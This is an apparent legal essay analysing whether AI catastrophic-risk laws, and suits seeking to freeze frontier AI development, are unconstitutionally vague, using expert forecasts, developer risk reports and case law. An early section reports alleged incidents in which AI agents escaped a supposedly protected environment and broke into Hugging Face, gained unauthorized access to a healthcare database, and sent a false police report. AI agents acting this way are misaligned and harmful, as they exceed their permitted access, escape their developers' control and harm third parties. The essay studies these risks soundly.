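In its introduction, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including human extinction, but does not specify what odds would be tolerable. Its main figure is the chance of about 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that the future of AI will go "really, really badly."

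Where the threshold lies still matters even if Amodei's 25 percent figure is roughly right, because a judge could not work out from that figure how much danger one release adds. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, which includes many companies and models that do not exist yet, and that future could go badly without a mass-casualty attack. Surveys of expert opinion about AI in general have the same limitation. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is evidence of how bad the harm could be, but it is little evidence of how likely the harm is.

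The complaint has better evidence in past events. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got out of a supposedly protected environment and broke into Hugging Face's online platform. The complaint says that OpenAI took days to notice. It also describes agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the July break-in and that Hugging Face published its own findings.

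These incidents would satisfy even the strictest meaning of "real-world", because a court can examine the logs and question the engineers. They could serve the same purpose as SeaWorld's reports of whales that bit trainers without badly hurting them. But a false tip to the police is far less harmful than mass casualties. The incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, and a court would still have to judge how likely a much worse loss of control is.

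#### A freeze based on capability

The order the nonprofits want does not depend on a probability. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing, and from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

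A company could obey this order without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but it would have to know what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or just as good at both but much cheaper to run. A judge could solve this by naming tests and scores. Whether a system directs research "autonomously" is also a matter of degree if engineers approve only some of its decisions.

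The freeze would be a poor match for the danger. In the invented example, it would apply if the model was more capable than its predecessor, whether the risk was 0.01 percent or 3 percent. It would also leave existing systems in use, although the complaint alleges they are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm."

The vagueness rule would affect this suit differently from a suit for penalties under a release ban. The nonprofits are asking for a court order, and the companies would know its terms before anyone could punish them for disobeying it. If the order is specific, that would resolve much of the concern about fair notice. The judge would still have to decide whether the law justifies an order at all. The nonprofits claim, in part, that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang, the California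 Supreme Court said that a public nuisance must be both substantial and unreasonable. Someone would therefore still have to decide what counts as "unreasonable", but a judge would do so first rather than a developer.

In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers urged caution about suits to prevent an AI disaster. Hetzscholdt found the evidence of safety problems substantial, but thought it much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technological development. This difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle for the nonprofits than vagueness. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled as of November 13.

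Other plaintiffs have proposed different conditions. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI could comply by accepting an overseer, but someone would have to decide what the overseer may approve. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment. If "ensure" means ruling out every failure, OpenAI would be in the same position as Pelron, the chemical company that could have met the government's demand only by closing its plant.

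## How far informed estimates of AI catastrophe agree

In *Johnson*, Scalia objected less to the lower courts' conflicting results than to their disagreement about what they were supposed to consider. Experts on AI catastrophe might disagree only about the size of the risk, or also about how to estimate it. Disagreement about how to estimate it would be much more useful to a company challenging a release ban.

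### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, which had 339 members from industry, academia and policy in November 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events.

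In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

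Fifty deaths is almost exactly the threshold in California's SB 53, but a developer has to answer a much narrower question than the panel, whose forecast covered every AI system in the world for more than two decades. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one this large could happen, so two experts could agree about what AI can do and still give different figures.

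*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from another group of 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. Each expert rated the risks they knew most about from a list of 24. On average, they estimated a 21 percent chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10 percent.

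Part of the explanation is that a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They also acknowledge that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different harms and different paths to them. One might have pictured a very expensive cyberattack and another a deadly virus. Judges disagreed over the residual clause in a similar way, picturing different events when they considered the same crime.

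### How much depends on the question

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people mean different things by "doom".

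Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a great deal. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to automate all human labor until 2116. The gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

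The format of the answer also affects estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. The finding came up in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a weaker effect among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

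A statute can fix the wording of the question, so these effects would not necessarily make a release ban vague. But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022 the Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, as Hadshar describes, and paid participants for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

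Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, measured the spread of the tournament's forecasts of human extinction from AI. After he excluded seven people who had answered exactly zero, the 95th percentile for the risk in an average year was about 489,000 times the 5th. Over the whole period to 2100, the two percentiles correspond to risks of 37 percent and about one in a million. This spread is much wider than the 300-fold difference between the invented reviewers' estimates in the earlier example.

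The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. They spent eight weeks on the question, and each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the skeptics' at the end. The gap is not typical of experts in general, because the Institute chose people who strongly disagreed, but its persistence shows that misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

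| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
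| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% | Kauk |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

One commenter on the 2022 tournament thought the two sides disagreed mostly about whether to take an inside or an outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from how AI works and what it might do, while taking the outside view means asking how often comparable things have happened. Because humanity has never gone extinct, people who take the outside view usually arrive at a low figure. If the commenter is right, the two sides disagreed about how to estimate the risk as well as about its size, much as Thomas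 and Alito did over sawed-off shotguns.

This evidence helps opponents of a release ban, but the studies were mostly about the distant future, while a developer has to judge a model for the few years before something better replaces it. The participants most and least worried about AI were much closer in their views of shorter periods. The same commenter quoted the tournament's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups.

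### How developers rate their own models

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In November the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". Hubinger was forecasting what AI might become over ten years, while Anthropic was rating one existing model, so the two statements do not contradict each other. Hubinger also considered current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

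Anthropic arrives at its ratings by argument rather than calculation. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic starts with a way that a model could cause a disaster, such as sabotaging its developer's work. It then defends a series of claims about that danger, drawing on its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the results of its alignment tests. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the August report likewise reviews each model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards before giving an overall level of risk.

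Anthropic describes the overall level of risk in words rather than as a probability. It called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", an assessment that excluded disasters in which people deliberately misuse the model. In April 2026 it called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its general rating for misaligned behavior in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

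An outsider cannot tell from these words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. In Anthropic's view it may not have grown at all, because the company later said the change reflected its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Even Anthropic has confused the two labels. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected a document on two new models that had described their alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. The error was harmless, but under a law that allowed only "very low" risks, it could have made a lawful release look unlawful.

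OpenAI's labels measure capability rather than risk. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model had "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices make a known biological or chemical threat. A model with High capability and strong safeguards might pose less risk than a weaker model with none, so nobody can usefully compare OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "low". A court could not derive the probability of a catastrophe from either label.

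### What people mean by "likely"

Legislators also write risk thresholds in words, and people interpret such words very differently. In 1989 Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that people took "likely" to mean anything from a 50 to a 95 percent chance. People also underestimate how much others disagree with them. Brun and Teigen asked doctors, for each of 14 phrases, to give a range that would include 90 percent of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges included less than 65 percent of those interpretations. Auditors did even worse when other researchers gave them a similar task.

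People also tend to read the same phrase as a higher probability when it refers to a more serious outcome, such as a grave illness instead of a mild one. The same reader might therefore take "material" to mean a different probability when the risk is mass death than when it is a late delivery.

Judges disagree about how high a probability each standard of proof requires. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the federal trial judge Jack Weinstein reported a survey that asked judges in his New York district to express the standards as percentages. Their answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent for "beyond a reasonable doubt" and from 60 to 75 percent for "clear and convincing" evidence. The survey was tiny, but it supports the Government's argument in *Johnson* that criminal law has always tolerated such differences. It does not show how judges would interpret "serious", "substantial" or "unreasonable"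 risk. Those terms probably leave more room for disagreement because they involve a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

A legislature could define its probability terms with numbers, as NATO's intelligence analysts do when they use "likely" for probabilities from 60 to 90 percent. But in an experiment with sentences from a United Nations climate report, readers often gave the probability terms different values from the official ones, even with the official list in front of them. Such misreadings would matter less in law, because a company's lawyers would look up the definition and a court would enforce it.

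### Narrower questions

Defenders of AI risk duties can reply that people agree more when the question is narrower and the answer has an established measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert takes to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest task, by this measure, that the best model could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

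Medians hide the disagreement within each group, but METR had already decided which tasks to count and what success meant, so nobody else had to. A legislature that adopted a capability trigger would also settle the method in advance.

Experts can disagree widely even when the question is precise. In 2025 the Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The experts all knew what would count as success, but they had to guess how fast AI would improve, which a developer testing a finished model does not have to do.

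Another of the Institute's studies, from 2025, came closer to the question raised by a release ban. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year. That rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 percent with safeguards on the models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The study linked the danger to a test developers can run and precautions they can take. But it estimated the risk from AI models in general, so a court would still have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to one release.

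#### Whether evaluators of the same model agree

The most useful evidence would come from several independent teams assessing the same model without seeing one another's conclusions, but little such evidence exists. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Fable 5.1 was well below Anthropic's own staff at AI research and engineering, and it reports that METR's outside testing produced consistent findings. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from the word "consistent" how close the two assessments were. Both also concerned what the model could do, which is easier to check than the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

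Evaluators can also agree for bad reasons. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 AI language models. Their answers varied far less than the human researchers' had, with a median of 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeated what people had written. Human evaluators who rely on the same published tests and read the same reports might also agree without much independent evidence.

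Agreement among informed estimates would do little to protect the public if their shared method were wrong. It could still help a law survive a vagueness challenge, because fair notice depends on whether a company can tell what the law requires. For example, drivers can understand a posted speed limit even if the engineers who set it misjudged the curve.

### How much expert disagreement courts accept

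Experts often contradict each other in court, and judges set no numerical limit on how far they may disagree. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before letting a jury hear the testimony. Judges can consider whether the method has been tested, its error rate, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. If the method passes, the other side can challenge the expert's conclusion through cross-examination and its own experts.

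Under the rule, conflicting results are much more acceptable than unreliable methods, as they were to Scalia in *Johnson*. Forecasts of AI catastrophe would have trouble meeting this rule. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger's estimate, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Without such a record, nobody can calculate how often the forecasts are wrong. The objection is much weaker against a laboratory exercise that measures how much a model helps beginners, because other testers can repeat the exercise.

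An expert might draw too strong a conclusion from a sound test. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on a study of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude their testimony because the gap between the data and the opinion was too great. A developer could make the same objection to a witness who inferred a 3 percent chance of mass death from a model's score on a biology test.

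These rules decide what evidence a jury may hear. Vagueness depends on whether a company could tell beforehand what the law required. Even if a state found a reliable expert and won over the jury, the developer could still argue that equally careful experts would have told it, before the release, that the model was safe enough. Courts have occasionally accepted a similar argument. The ruling on drug analogues, which relied on a lack of scientific consensus, is probably the best precedent for a developer whose own experts were divided, but it would help much less if they had all warned against the release.

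## Whether civil penalties and expert defendants lower the standard

The state AI laws carry civil penalties rather than prison terms, and most of their duties fall on a few rich companies that employ both lawyers and safety researchers. Defenders of these laws can argue that such companies need less warning than a driver or a pedestrian, so courts should accept wording that they would strike down in a criminal statute. The Supreme Court has often said that civil laws may be less precise than criminal ones, but it has not said how much less precise they may be.

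### The shop that sold roach clips

Courts usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). Flipside, a shop in the Illinois village, sold records, jewelry, pipes, rolling papers and a mirror painted with the word "Cocaine." In 1978 the village began requiring a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." A license cost $150, and the shop had to record each buyer's name and address for the police. Violations carried a fine of $10 to $500 per day. Flipside sued instead of applying for a license.

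Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the amount of vagueness the Constitution tolerates depends partly on the kind of law:

- Economic rules face a looser test, because they often cover a narrow subject and businesses should read the law before they act.
- A business may be able to ask officials what a rule means.
- Civil penalties allow more vagueness than criminal ones, because a mistake costs less.
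- A scienter requirement can make up for some vagueness, especially for poor notice.
- A law that threatens constitutional rights such as free speech faces a stricter test. Marshall thought this was perhaps the most important factor.

These factors did not decide Flipside's own case. The village admitted that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal". It was meant to discourage the use of drug paraphernalia, and few shops wanted to be known for selling it. Marshall therefore tested the ordinance as if it were a criminal law and found it clear enough. One of the shop's operators admitted selling roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and the police chief had never seen anyone use one for anything else. The shop also displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* near its pipes. The Court never had to decide whether a vaguer ordinance would have survived because its penalties were civil.

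Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticizes the factors as "blunt categorizations", and a law that makes AI developers publish their safety plans shows why. It is an economic rule with civil penalties, which favors the state, but it also compels speech, which favors the developer. Marshall did not explain how to weigh factors that conflict. The Montana Supreme Court later held the state's speed rule void partly because it also failed to explain this.

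A release ban would also match only part of the list. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), three Justices allowed a facial challenge to a loitering ban and contrasted it with a law that "simply regulates business behavior and contains a scienter requirement." The AI release bans regulated business behavior but had no scienter requirement.

### What experts can be expected to know

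The appeals court in Flipside's case had complained that the village never explained what a roach clip was. Marshall answered that the term was clear enough in the drug paraphernalia industry, and that Flipside could easily have looked it up. AI developers similarly know what a training run is, but "unreasonable risk of critical harm" is not an industry term, and a developer that looked it up would find no accepted figure for how much risk is unreasonable.

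Expertise should help more with measuring a risk than with deciding how much is too much. A company's biologists, if they are good, can find out what a beginner could learn from its model, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger a legislature was willing to accept. Expertise is of limited help even with measurement, since well-informed forecasters of AI catastrophe have still disagreed widely after weeks of discussion.

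The Supreme Court has struck down a law as too vague even though it applied to experts. Pennsylvania required doctors who performed abortions to take special care if the fetus was viable (able to survive outside the womb) or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable." In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Court found it unclear whether a doctor's honest judgment was enough, or whether the doctor could be punished because other experts disagreed. The Court also found it unclear whether "may be viable" meant a lower probability than "viable". The law had no scienter requirement for misjudging viability, and the Court noted that experts were likely to disagree about particular cases.

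A doctor estimating whether a fetus is viable faces much the same problem as a developer estimating how dangerous a model is, and the doctor has far more past cases to learn from. *Colautti* is therefore a strong answer to the claim that experts need less protection from vague laws. But the Pennsylvania law imposed criminal as well as civil liability, and it burdened a right to abortion that the Court then recognized and has since rejected. Both features called for a stricter vagueness test than a release ban would face.

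#### Asking the government

Flipside did not use the village's procedure for requesting an official interpretation. Its owner did ask the village attorney which items the ordinance covered, and the attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection."

New York's new AI office could offer something similar, since it can make rules. If a developer asked whether a particular set of safeguards was enough and the office said yes, it could hardly fine the company later for relying on that answer. If the office said only that the risk must not be unreasonable, the company would be as unsure of what the law requires as a Montana driver who asked the Attorney General for a safe speed.

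Marshall also gave less weight to arbitrary enforcement than courts do in street policing cases. He wrote that when a business rule is challenged before anyone has enforced it, the main question is whether the rule gives fair warning. Village officials had given confused testimony about which items needed a license, and they relied heavily on police officers' judgment. Marshall thought the risk of arbitrary enforcement was real but not enough to void the ordinance, because the village could still adopt clearer regulations. If an AI developer argued that an attorney general might use a ban against political enemies, a court would probably reject the argument until the developer had evidence of such enforcement.

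### Civil penalties as severe as criminal ones

In *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the Government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to strike down a civil law for vagueness only if it was "unintelligible". Gorsuch rejected this in his separate opinion. He argued that if courts are lenient because civil penalties are less harsh, they should recognize that many are now harsher than criminal ones. A government can impose ruinous fines, take someone's home, revoke a professional license or confine a person indefinitely without a criminal charge. He thought due process would rarely require less notice in a civil case than in a criminal one.

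*Giaccio v. Pennsylvania* (1966) gave Gorsuch some older support. A jury acquitted a man of a gun offense but made him pay about $231 toward the cost of prosecuting him. The state argued that the vagueness rule did not apply because this was a civil matter. The Supreme Court held that a state could not escape the rule by calling a law civil, and it struck the law down because jurors had no standard for deciding who should pay.

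In *A. B. Small Co. v. American Sugar Refining Co.* (1925), a civil case, the Court also refused to enforce the wartime ban on unreasonable prices. A buyer had tried to get out of a contract by arguing that the price of the sugar was unreasonably high. The Court answered that the ban was "no rule or standard at all", for civil purposes as well as criminal ones. So even under the looser test, a civil law must have some standard. A release ban has a better claim to having one than the price law did, because of negligence law.

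No other Justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. Kagan and three other Justices relied on a 1951 decision that applied the strictest vagueness test to deportation because the penalty is so severe. Gorsuch asked why Congress should have to speak more clearly to deport someone than to take away a citizen's home. Roberts thought the clause was clear enough under either test, so he did not decide which one applied.

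Under Kagan's approach, an AI developer would have to show that its penalty was comparable in severity to deportation, which would be hard. The publication laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. The abandoned release bans had much larger penalties, up to $30 million under New York's. The company could add that a court order keeping its main product off the market might cost far more than any fine, and that a ruling that it had recklessly endangered thousands of people would ruin its reputation. A judge may still hesitate to compare these losses, though serious, with deportation.

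Under Gorsuch's approach, the company would not have to compare penalties. It still might lose, because he accepted that fair notice depends partly on the nature of the law. A court that demanded as much notice in civil cases as in criminal ones could still ask what a large developer, rather than an ordinary person, would have understood.

### Penalties that nobody saw coming

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for television networks because they lacked fair notice, even though networks employ people to study the indecency rules. Fox had broadcast two awards shows, in 2002 and 2003, on which celebrities swore. ABC had broadcast a police drama that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. At the time, the FCC did not generally treat an isolated swear word as indecent. It announced a stricter policy in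 2004 and then applied it to these earlier broadcasts. It fined ABC's stations about $1.24 million in total, slightly more than the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

All eight Justices who took part ruled for the networks. Kennedy's opinion treated the lack of notice as a due process violation even though the sanctions were civil. Fox won even though the FCC had not fined it, partly because an official finding of indecency could harm its reputation.

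*Fox* would protect an AI developer from a regulator that changed its mind. If New York's office announced that a safeguard was adequate and later decided it was not, the office could not penalize companies for releases made in between. The case offers less help to a developer that challenges the wording of a statute. The Court struck down neither the ban on indecent broadcasts nor the FCC's new policy, and it left the FCC free to apply that policy to later programs.

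A company may also lack notice if an agency has never explained its reading of a rule. General Electric drained old electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and rinsed them with solvent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required companies to burn the contaminated solvent. General Electric first distilled it to reuse the clean part, then burned the remaining PCBs. The EPA decided that distilling was not allowed and fined the company $25,000.

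In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading of its rules as permissible but set aside the fine. The court required that a company reading the rules and the agency's public statements in good faith be able to identify what the agency wanted with "ascertainable certainty", and General Electric could not have done so. The EPA's own offices had disagreed about the rules. General Electric was one of the companies that knew most about transformers, but that expertise did not enable it to predict how the EPA would read its own regulations.

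Suppose New York's office privately decided that a "material" risk of catastrophe meant one chance in 10,000. Under *General Electric*, it would have to publish that figure before it penalized anyone for using a higher one. The case helps a defendant less when an attorney general enforces a release ban directly in court. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit required less certainty about the statute's meaning because judges were interpreting it themselves rather than deferring to an agency.

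### An order to be reasonable

A file-sharing program, LimeWire, on a billing manager's computer at the medical laboratory LabMD exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for medical tests. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. Violating the order could bring a penalty of up to $41,484, and each day the violation continued could count as a separate violation.

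In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit held that the FTC's order was unenforceable because it set "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined a hearing at which the FTC accused LabMD of leaving out a security measure, x. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would testify that it does not. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC might come back to demand y and then z, and the court would end up managing the company.

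The same two experts could appear in a trial over the release of an AI model, so opponents of a release ban have good reason to cite the case. But the Eleventh Circuit objected only to the order. It assumed that LabMD's carelessness had broken the underlying statute, which the Third Circuit had found clear enough to apply to Wyndham. In a blog post with a co-author, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2018) called the opinion "quite narrow" and thought the FTC could continue much of its work on data security.

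Courts can reasonably demand more precision from an order than from a statute. Legislators have to write in advance for every company, including those that do not exist yet, while an agency that has just spent years investigating one laboratory should be able to say what the laboratory needs to fix. To have LabMD held in contempt, the FTC would also have had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, whereas a plaintiff in an ordinary civil case usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not.

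*LabMD* would matter most after a state had won its case. The judge would have to specify the tests, safeguards or access controls a developer must adopt, rather than just order it to make its next model reasonably safe. The same requirement would apply to orders like those some states and nonprofits are now seeking against AI companies.

### Whether a published risk assessment is speech

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Courts apply one of three free-speech tests to such laws. The strictest generally applies when the government dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive it. An intermediate test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The most lenient applies to required disclosures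 that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws that qualify for it survive.

These tests concern whether the government may require the speech at all, not how clearly it has explained the requirement. But a court that finds a serious First Amendment burden on speech is also likely to apply Marshall's stricter vagueness test.

A developer would argue that a risk assessment is an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest free-speech test and blocked two California disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required businesses to give their views on risks to children. Assessing whether a model might help kill 50 people also requires judgment, on a subject scientists disagree about. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about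 acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The stricter vagueness test exists because people may avoid lawful speech when they cannot tell what the law prohibits. That could easily happen under SB 53. A company unsure of what a court would consider misleading might publish a few bland sentences about risk and leave out its real concerns.

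The state would answer that a developer is only describing its own product. Judge Bernal accepted a similar argument about AB 2013, California's training-data law. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models. The state could also point out that Flipside made a free-speech claim, objecting that the village treated pipes differently if the shop displayed them near books about drugs. Marshall rejected the claim because the village was regulating the sale of the pipes, not the books.

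The cancer warnings also differ from a risk assessment because they made businesses repeat the government's view that a product was dangerous. Under SB 53, a developer that considers its model harmless can say so. A safety framework is even easier to defend, because it mostly describes what the company already does. One of the 2024 rulings suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

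The state's argument is therefore stronger for the framework than for the assessment. The framework is still at some risk, because Bernal chose the intermediate test for AB 2013 rather than the most lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its free-speech claim as the case developed. Requiring an estimate of catastrophe is open to more doubt than requiring a list of data sources, as AB 2013 does. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments, and not to make them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

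A release ban requires a much harder estimate, but a court is less likely to treat it as a rule about speech, unless the judge accepts that a model's answers are its developer's own speech. When legislators gave up the bans, they weakened the vagueness objection but strengthened the free-speech objection.

### What scienter can cure

A scienter requirement helps when there is a definite fact for the defendant to know. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a trucking company was sending carbon disulfide, a highly flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel for the third time when the cargo exploded and injured about 60 people. A federal regulation told drivers with dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable, and, where feasible". The company argued that this wording was too vague for a criminal charge.

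The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, largely because the law punished only those who knowingly violated the regulation. Prosecutors would have to prove that a safer practicable route existed, and that the company either knew about it and chose the tunnel anyway or deliberately avoided finding out. The Court added that it is not unfair to make people who deliberately go "perilously close" to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line.

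A legislature could write an AI law like the regulation in *Boyce*. It might forbid a company to release a model if the company knows of a practicable safeguard that would greatly reduce the danger and decides not to use it. The company would have to know about the safeguard, as the carrier in *Boyce* had to know about the safer route. "Practicable" would still be a matter of degree, but a company that had tested a safeguard, found that it worked and dropped it to save a week would have little basis for calling the law vague.

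A scienter requirement does much less to cure vagueness when the law doesn't define what it forbids. The word "willfully" did not save the ban on unreasonable prices, and "reason to know" did not save the children's privacy rules in *NetChoice*. A law that punished only "knowingly" creating an unreasonable risk could require either that the company knew how large the risk was or that it knew the risk was too large. The first reading leaves the threshold as uncertain as before. Under the second, a company that sincerely believed its risk was acceptable would escape liability, however reckless that belief was.

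#### A developer that breaks its own limit

The publication laws avoid some of this difficulty because the company sets its own limit. Suppose the hypothetical developer that promised to keep yearly risk below 0.5 percent gets an estimate of 0.7 percent from its safety team, and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The company knew both numbers and chose the limit, so it could not plausibly claim to have lacked notice.

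The case is harder if the company promised only to keep the risk "acceptably low". Executives could say that they considered 0.7 percent acceptable, and the promise would contain no figure to contradict them. The court might still have evidence of what the company meant, such as an earlier decision to hold back a model at 0.4 percent, or a memo in which the safety team called the risk unacceptable. The company's complaint about vagueness is also less sympathetic because it chose the words itself. But the law forced it to write something, and courts do not usually punish people merely for drafting badly.

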